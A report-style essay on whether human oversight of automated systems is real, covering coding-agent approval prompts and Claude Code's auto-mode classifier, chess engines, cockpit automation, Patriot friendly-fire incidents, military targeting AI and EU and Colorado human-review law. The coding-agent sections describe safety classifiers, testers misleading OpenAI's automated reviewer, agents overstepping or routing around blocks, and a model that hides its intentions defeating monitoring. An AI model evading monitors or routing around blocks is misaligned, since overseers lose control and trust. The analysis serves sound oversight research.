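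Overseeing a coding agent involves checking both the finished code and the actions the agent took while writing it. A command that uploads a password may leave no trace in the code, so a developer could read every line and still miss it.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and people reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that they still exercise judgment when the question suits them.

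A developer can compare an agent's plan with what she wanted, but to judge a command she has to predict its technical effect, often from a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agents in commercial use, finds that these one-line prompts carry the least information, while plans and previews of changed files carry the most. The command may not contain the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, in which the user approves whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had approved everything in advance and 31 in which the prompt gave them too little information.

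Developers' own accounts also suggest that intent is what they can judge best. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they had stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who inspected the changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to examine.

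But the contrast between 3% and 39% has other possible explanations. A plan covers many steps, so it offers more to object to. A developer who objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, would object to something in 39% of sixteen-step plans without being any more attentive to plans than to prompts. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better one. In an April 2026 copy of Claude Code's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the alternative to approval is "Keep planning", which sends the developer's comments back for another round of planning. People may also ask for plans mainly when the work is difficult or when they intend to supervise it closely.

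So the 39% shows that people use their authority over plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. To test that, researchers would have to plant a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with the prompts. Even a developer who caught it would be approving only a plan, and the agent might do something else an hour later.

### The classifier takes over

Anthropic made the classifier the default from 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this setting, called *auto mode*, the agent no longer waits for the developer's approval. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and after a block the agent usually looks for another way to proceed. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

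In this documented case, people had kept the right to refuse each command but had largely stopped using it to catch dangerous ones, and the company then gave the routine decisions to a machine. However, the change could add a safeguard for the quarter of sessions that had been running without any checks. The developer can still switch back, and the change didn't affect anyone who had set a different default.

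Anthropic's other evidence for the change is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also says these data are specific to Claude Code. Other apps could show people prompts more like Yan's, and human approval did far better on those.

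An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a question the user is best placed to answer. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier set of proposed changes but has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

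Those 52 cases also make the machine look worse than the experiment does, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample includes only actions that people noticed, some of them in time to stop them, so it can't show whether people or the machine catch more overall. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

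OpenAI had already added a similar arrangement to Codex in April and gave the same reason, that constant prompts push people to approve blindly or turn the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can work freely, and 720 would have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, which reduced the requests reaching a person from 720 to three.

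The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. But testers misled it into approving commands, and OpenAI warns that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### What stayed with the developer

The developer still sets the task, and she can ask for a plan and review the finished code before using it. She can also forbid particular commands, and Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation says these rules apply in every mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if a program is running it with no person present.

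Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that some customers do so. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without his approval.

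These people chose the cases they wanted to decide, so they may pay more attention than someone who gets a prompt every few minutes, though nobody has measured whether they do. They also have to recognise risky sessions in advance. Once auto mode is running, the classifier controls which actions go ahead, and an action it wrongly labels safe never reaches the developer.

### Experienced users interrupt more

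Before the change of default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had examined how people's habits shift with experience. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so in over 40%. Yet they also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it.)

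Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, replacing approval before each action with a veto. If this is right, the rise in automatic approval does not mean that they have stopped paying attention.

Experienced users may instead be supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without stepping in. A user who approves actions automatically has no prompts to refuse, so she has to interrupt the agent to object. Her interruption rate can therefore rise even if she objects no more often than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions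 may have differed from other users from the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user provided missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

Independent surveys support parts of both readings. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, so the active supervision that Anthropic describes seems to exist. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the actions they approved, and used no more safeguards than other developers. Only 20% of all the developers in that survey kept or checked logs of what their agents had done.

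Both readings could be true. Experienced developers may steer the agent's general direction better while checking its individual commands less. Interrupting works well enough if the agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong file, because the developer can stop it and restore the old version, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

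## Records of older crews: chess, airliner cockpits and air defence

Coding agents have been in wide use for only a few years, but chess players, pilots and air defence crews have worked for decades beside machines that are better than them at part of the job. A correspondence chess player has days to think about each move, while a pilot or a missile operator may have less than a minute, with lives at stake.

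### Chess with engines

In *freestyle* chess, players may use any computer program they like. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first large online freestyle tournament in 2005. They ran chess programs, or engines, on three ordinary computers and finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their way of working with the engines more than their own chess skill.

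One tournament could be luck, but Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo, compared the whole series of freestyle events from 2005 to 2008 with engines playing alone in the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to examine 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of the top places. The teams took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by average error per move.

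The second measure is probably the better guide to quality. A team that consults several engines tends to choose the move most of them rank first, and Stockfish may rank it first too. Regan's analysis also rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, far less than the players took, though he argues that this is enough to compare overall quality. So even at the height of freestyle chess, adding a person gave a modest advantage at best.

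The person's main job in those teams was to decide which engine to believe when they disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*. The engines later became so strong that this stopped being worthwhile. When engines built on very different principles appeared, choosing between them mattered again, but by then a program could do the choosing. The post describes how Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy, into one that played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone.

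The capability gap is now enormous. The best engines have ratings roughly 800 points above the best human player's, a gap at which the person would expect to score about one point in a hundred games. (Engines and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, so this is only a rough figure.)

People still play with engines in correspondence chess, where a game can last more than a year. Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022), which summarises a New York Times article, reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship were draws. Human error decided some of the others.

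Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that 126 of the next final's 136 games were draws and that the ten wins came only from the sudden death of a former champion, A. S. Dronov. The ten players who gained those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. In effect, nobody won a game on the board in nearly three years of play. The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play.

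These draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. Both sides have a person and an engine, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two very strong sides will draw whatever the people add. A better test would have a person using an engine play against the same engine running alone for the same amount of time.

The players say they matter. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, said he builds a small advantage and slowly presses it until even an engine can't save his opponent. A player like him still chooses the opening, the lines to examine in depth, and which of several nearly equal moves to send.

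Simon Hradecky, a correspondence chess player, made the fullest case for human judgment in the mid-2000s, in an article for the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) titled *… but they need to use their own brains!!*. He showed five positions from three of his own games in which engines had gone wrong. In one game, he noticed that his opponent relied on the engine Fritz 8 and that Fritz misjudged a certain endgame. He steered the game into that endgame, and his opponent played the move Fritz ranked highest and lost.

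Hradecky admits that some other engines found the right move, so part of his skill was knowing which engine to distrust. In another game, he took a knight, partly because the engines agreed with him, and gave away what he had thought was a certain win. Today's engines are far stronger than Fritz 8, so players are much less likely to find such mistakes.

A correspondence chess player has real authority in the fullest sense, since she has days to think, can consult other engines, and nothing happens until she sends a move. She has kept this authority as the capability gap between her and the engines has grown. But she keeps it because the competition is between people, and it now makes little difference to the results. A bank would have no commercial reason to keep an operator who made so little difference.

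### Machines that limit the pilot

International aviation rules give the *pilot in command*, normally the captain, final authority over the aircraft. The captain may break other rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary. But since the 1980s, manufacturers have installed machines that restrict what the captain can do.

In modern Airbus airliners, starting with the A320 in 1988, the pilot's stick sends a request to a computer. In normal operation, the computer won't bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, pull up at more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal force of gravity), or let it stall (lose lift because the nose is too high for the speed). Boeing's 777 instead makes the controls heavier as the pilot approaches the edge of safe flight, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

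Airbus's design saves time for a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead, because she can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. Boeing's design allows for an emergency in which the aircraft must exceed its limits. In 1985, for example, a China Airlines crew pulled about 5 g to recover a Boeing 747 from a dive over the Pacific. They bent the aircraft but landed it. A hard limit at 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, though it might also have prevented the dive.

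Both approaches depend on sensors. On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, a faulty unit sent wrong data about the angle of the wings to the airflow, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down. Australia's accident investigators reported that the captain pulled back on his stick but the aircraft at first seemed not to respond. The two plunges injured more than a hundred people.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a right to override can also fail. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain repeatedly corrected this with a switch on the control wheel, but each time the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The pilots could have cut power to the motor MCAS used, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power five months later. But they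 couldn't turn the heavy backup wheel by hand at high speed, so they switched the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In this report's terms, these machines refused to comply, but they had no aim of their own and were applying a fixed rule to false data. Besides an override switch, an operator therefore needs to know that the machine is acting and how to stop it, and must be physically able to fly without it.

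### A machine that takes the controls

Some fighter aircraft have a system that can take full control from the pilot for a few seconds. The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in its F-16s in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where it could no longer avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and returns control to the pilot.

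The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system cannot wait for the pilot's approval, because it is meant partly for pilots who have passed out. Over Arizona in 2016, a trainee lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived toward the ground. The system pulled the jet out of the dive while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

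Pilots had good reason to fear a machine that might take the controls during combat or low flying. The designers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits so long that a pilot who was awake and had seen the ground would already have pulled up, so it rarely overrules a deliberate choice. Pilots can also override it. The break-even test for a human veto applies here in reverse, because the machine can veto the pilot, and the designers passed it by making wrongful vetoes extremely rare.

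### The collision at Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns of other aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems exchange signals to coordinate, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The crews fly the manoeuvres themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board, many of them children, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alarm and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by telephone. The 2004 report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, gives this sequence:

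- **50 seconds before the collision:** TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
- **43 seconds:** The controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds:** TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one pilot pointed out that the system said to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.
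- **29 seconds:** The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev continued to descend.
- **13 seconds:** The Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending because of TCAS. The controller didn't register the message.
- **8 seconds:** TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb harder.

The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. The BFU found that the international rules, national rules and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave the most weight to looking out of the window and following the controller, and described TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, a similar conflict between instructions from a controller and TCAS had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide, and the violent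 manoeuvre that avoided the collision injured about 100 people.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made the rule explicit. A crew must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend unless following it would endanger the aircraft, even if the controller has told them to do the opposite. Once a crew reports that they are following TCAS, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

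This was reassignment, adopted for safety after public investigation. The captain still has formal final authority and moves the controls, but for about half a minute the machine decides whether the aircraft goes up or down. From 2009, Airbus went further and offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself, so the pilot only has to watch and can take over.

TCAS had better information than the controller in those last seconds, because his screen didn't show its instructions to the crews. But crews also have reason to obey TCAS because it coordinates the two aircraft. The Boeing was told to descend on the basis that the Tupolev would climb. When the Tupolev's crew instead followed the controller's instruction to descend, the Boeing's correct response became part of the cause of the collision. If one crew judges each TCAS instruction on its merits, the other can't know what it will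 do and loses the protection that coordination provides. Two equally sensible crews are safer if both follow the same source, even if its judgment is no better than theirs.

This argument applies only to work where people must coordinate within seconds. On the fraud desk, one operator's decision to release a payment doesn't make another operator's correct decision dangerous.

### Patriot crews in 2003

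While ICAO was preparing to give TCAS priority over controllers, the US Army was learning what could happen when operators trusted a machine too much. Its Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them, and shoot down the hostile ones. In automatic mode, a battery fires at a target that meets its criteria unless an operator vetoes the shot.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the crew. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The crew electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got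 no answer, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft flying home.

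Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a commander had ordered the launchers made ready without intending them to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. During those ten days, a US F-16 pilot had also fired at a Patriot radar, mistaking it for an enemy one, but no one was hurt.

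The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, friendly aircraft could come into a unit's view millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

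A minute would probably have been enough for an operator who could see the airspace picture and suspected a false alarm. The operators who shot down the Tornado had the right not to fire, but no evidence that would have led them to use it, so slowing the system down would have helped little.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires their design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

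Such weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. But the directive exempts several kinds, including systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode seems to fit that description, which would exempt it from the directive's strictest review.

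Its other requirements address several of the failures of 2003. Designers must make clear to trained operators what the system will do and what operators must do, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Testing must include realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts.

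The 2023 text may soon be replaced, so anyone relying on it should check for a newer version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for military AI to respect the chain of command and to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that acts first and lets a person intervene would satisfy that definition.

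In a letter to the defence secretary that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or killing civilians. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also objected to the "compressed" timetable. The 2003 inquiries didn't have to consider manipulation by an enemy, because the Tornado was misclassified by accident, but an enemy who knew the broad criteria could try to trigger them.

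A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text does not guarantee this for individual shots. The official may mean that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, which is also true of a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

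### AI and the choice of targets

Military planners also use AI earlier in the process, to suggest targets for people to approve. In February 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza, based partly on interviews with current and former officers. Tal Mimran, a legal scholar who had advised on targeting as a reserve officer, said that reviewing and approving a single air strike used to take up to 20 people a day or more. With AI, he said, the military was approving hundreds of strikes a week.

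An intelligence officer said he had caught an error in the files of several people whose only incriminating evidence was an Arabic spreadsheet titled "finals". The spreadsheet was an exam list naming at least a thousand students. He said those people could have been wrongly flagged if he had missed the error, and he worried that young officers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. The military said its analysts, together with senior officers, independently examine the targets AI suggests.

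This is one officer's account of a mistake somebody noticed, but it shows what a useful check can look like. He could open the document, read it, and see that it had nothing to do with fighting. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, AI had taken over much of the gathering and analysis, and his veto worked because he went back to those stages instead of just approving the result.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine contrasts present practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. People would then veto actions instead of approving them beforehand,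 and in some cases would lose the veto too. The Pentagon responded that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both the response and the doctrine could be accurate, since the doctrine describes possible future systems.

People may not notice when these systems fail. In October, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. This may be partly because some projects were at an early stage. The division that manages training on the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of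 its ten posts.

### Why authority moved in some crews and not in others

The cases differ in how much time people have to judge, whether anyone can establish that the machine was right, and how much the machine may decide.

| Crew | Time to judge | Can people check the machine? | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess | Days | Usually, with other engines | Suggest a move |
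| Ground-collision avoidance | None, if the pilot has fainted | Yes, from flight recordings | Fly the aircraft for a few seconds |
| TCAS | About half a minute | Yes, from flight and radar recordings | Decide whether to climb or descend |
| Patriot in automatic mode | About a minute | Mostly after firing | Classify a target and fire |
| AI-supported targeting | Minutes to days | Sometimes never | Suggest whom or what to attack |

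Lack of time explains only part of the pattern, although it is the usual argument for handing a decision to a machine. Time helps only if the person can use it to improve the decision. Chess players have plenty of time and can now add little. The Patriot operators had about a minute, but with better information they might have saved two lives.

A checkable standard of success seems to matter more. Engineers can run TCAS through large numbers of recorded and simulated encounters and count how often the aircraft would have collided. They can test a ground-collision system against real terrain. When ICAO told crews to obey TCAS, it could rely on evidence gathered before anyone's life depended on the rule. Nobody can test a targeting system this way if, for many of the people it flagged, the armed forces never establish whether they were fighters, and a long record of approvals would show only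 that officers had agreed with the system.

The limits on what the machine may do make such testing possible. TCAS chooses a vertical manoeuvre, and only when two aircraft are close. Patriot's task was also narrow, but its software had to tell friend from enemy in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and a mistake was irreversible. Limiting the machine to a few actions is therefore not enough, because the situations in which it acts must also be few and regular enough for engineers to test.

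These conditions give some support for letting the fraud system place short holds by itself, since the bank can easily undo them. They give much less support for letting the system close accounts or report customers to the police, where mistakes do more harm and may take years to discover.

None of the machines in the chess, cockpit and Patriot records had general ability. Each was much better than its operators at one task, and the operators could still understand what that task was. TCAS has better information than a captain about the position and speed of nearby aircraft, but about almost nothing else. The captain can follow its instructions for half a minute and keep her authority over the rest of the flight, because TCAS gives no instructions about the weather, the fuel or where to land. If a machine were better than her at judging those too, she would no longer have the better judgment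 on any part of the flight.

These machines also couldn't explain their outputs. TCAS repeated a few fixed phrases, and the Patriot display showed a symbol. The Tupolev's crew would probably have climbed if TCAS had been able to tell them that the Boeing was already descending and that the controller couldn't see the TCAS warnings. But the Patriot crew might have found it even harder to hold fire if their system had been able to give a fluent but false explanation of why the Tornado was a missile.

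## Legal duties: what counts as proof that a person decided

Engineers can use flight recordings to work out whether a captain was right to follow TCAS, but a regulator checking whether an operator really made a decision often has only a log with the operator's name in it. Lawmakers in Europe and Colorado now ask for more evidence than that.

Lawmakers have placed few legal duties on a bank's fraud desk. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud, and the statute Colorado passed in 2026 also seems to exclude fraud prevention. No such exemption covers the same bank's lending desk, where an AI system scores each loan application and a loan officer approves or rejects it.

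### Two European duties

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

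The word "solely" lets companies try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the decision. Regulators have partly closed this loophole. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that a token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by in effect considering who had real authority over the loan. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

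Article 14 of the AI Act begins with the machine's design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the people assigned to do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
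- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some police and border work is exempt. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

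These duties don't apply yet. This year the EU delayed its high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as lending, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but not what would prove that she does it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulation can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that she can still tell when to. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act's approach to oversight suits AI agents badly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people. They also say that many agents may not count as high-risk.

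### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decision-making takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when a tool's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar matter, meaning it is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the statute makes no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. In its comments on the rules, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked the state to presume that general-purpose tools are not covered where a person "retains full decision authority".

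Under the rules that the state's Department of Law adopted on 19 November, the presumption is nearly the opposite. Staney (2026) quotes the central rule, Rule 6.2, in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the company looks at it before or during the decision, the state presumes that this output materially influenced the decision. On the lending desk, the presumption applies as soon as the officer sees the score, even if she then reads the whole file.

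The bank can rebut the presumption with evidence that the officer independently analysed substantial information other than the score. The evidence should also show that she had enough time, the authority to conduct her own review, and expertise in the subject. Decisions that went against the tool's output also help the bank's case. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review, which it can't do if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list.

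An October draft applied the presumption only if the decision matched the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). At a hearing that month, participants disagreed about what to presume when a tool and an independent reviewer reach the same result, as Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports. The adopted text drops the matching condition. That seems sensible, since a careful officer and one who never opens a file will both agree with a good system nearly all the time.

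A bank that fails to rebut the presumption has not broken the law, but it must tell applicants that it uses the tool, explain a refusal within 30 days, and offer a human review on request where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must not use AI assistance. To decline a review, the bank needs specific evidence that one would be commercially unreasonable, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

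Enforcement looks fairly weak for now. Only Colorado's Attorney General can bring a case, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. xAI has also challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the state can't enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion from xAI, which xAI may never file.

The presumption also concerns influence, which is slightly different from final authority. An officer who checks the score against the file and accepts it for good reasons has real authority, but the score has still influenced her. The bank's safest course might be to hide the score until she has decided. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office asked for comments on two possible standards when it announced the October hearing.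 One would have accepted a judgment recorded before the person saw the output as rebuttal evidence. But in the trials with physicians and heart sounds, people who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first, and on some measures they did worse. A bank could therefore prove that its officers decide independently without improving their decisions.

The law also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's second income can lead the reviewer to refuse her a loan, even if the tool gives no score. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that the adopted rules cover output used to filter, organise or narrow what the decision-maker considers. It will take actual cases to show when a summary counts as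 narrowing.

### Green's objection, and a reply

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against oversight duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight required, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, he argued. An agency can answer criticism of its system by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

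The crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can shift from a company to the person supervising its machine. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* recounts that the automated system failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and the car killed her. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show and bore some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a system that rarely required intervention, which people do badly. Htin calls someone in this position a "liability sponge".

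The objection is strongest where the AI most exceeds human ability. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours no doctor can see. If the law requires a doctor to verify the tool's findings, she will be in breach however hard she tries, because she can't see the tumours herself.

One reply is that putting the burden of proof on the bank removes much of the incentive Green describes. If the law requires only that a person be present, the bank gains by having the officer sign, whether or not she reads anything. In Colorado, her signature doesn't help the bank unless it can show that she had time, information and authority. Otherwise, the state treats the machine's score as part of the decision, and the resulting duties fall on the bank rather than on her.

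A burden of proof doesn't answer Green's first point, though, because it can't make people better at spotting errors. Green himself proposes a heavier burden. Before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to show that using it is appropriate and that empirical evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then get public approval. Showing that reviewers catch mistakes, as Green would require, is harder than showing that a person examined the case independently, as Colorado requires, but it is much closer to what an applicant would want to know.

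### What a 2% rate of overruling means

Suppose two lending desks each handle 1,000 applications a month, and the officer at each desk overrules the machine 20 times. At the first desk, the machine is good and the officer is careful. At the second, the machine is worse, and the officer rejects about one recommendation in fifty at random so that her log doesn't look empty.

| | Careful officer | Inattentive officer |
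|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine | 20 | 100 |
| Errors she overrules | 18 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations she overrules | 2 | 18 |
| Rate of overruling | 2% | 2% |
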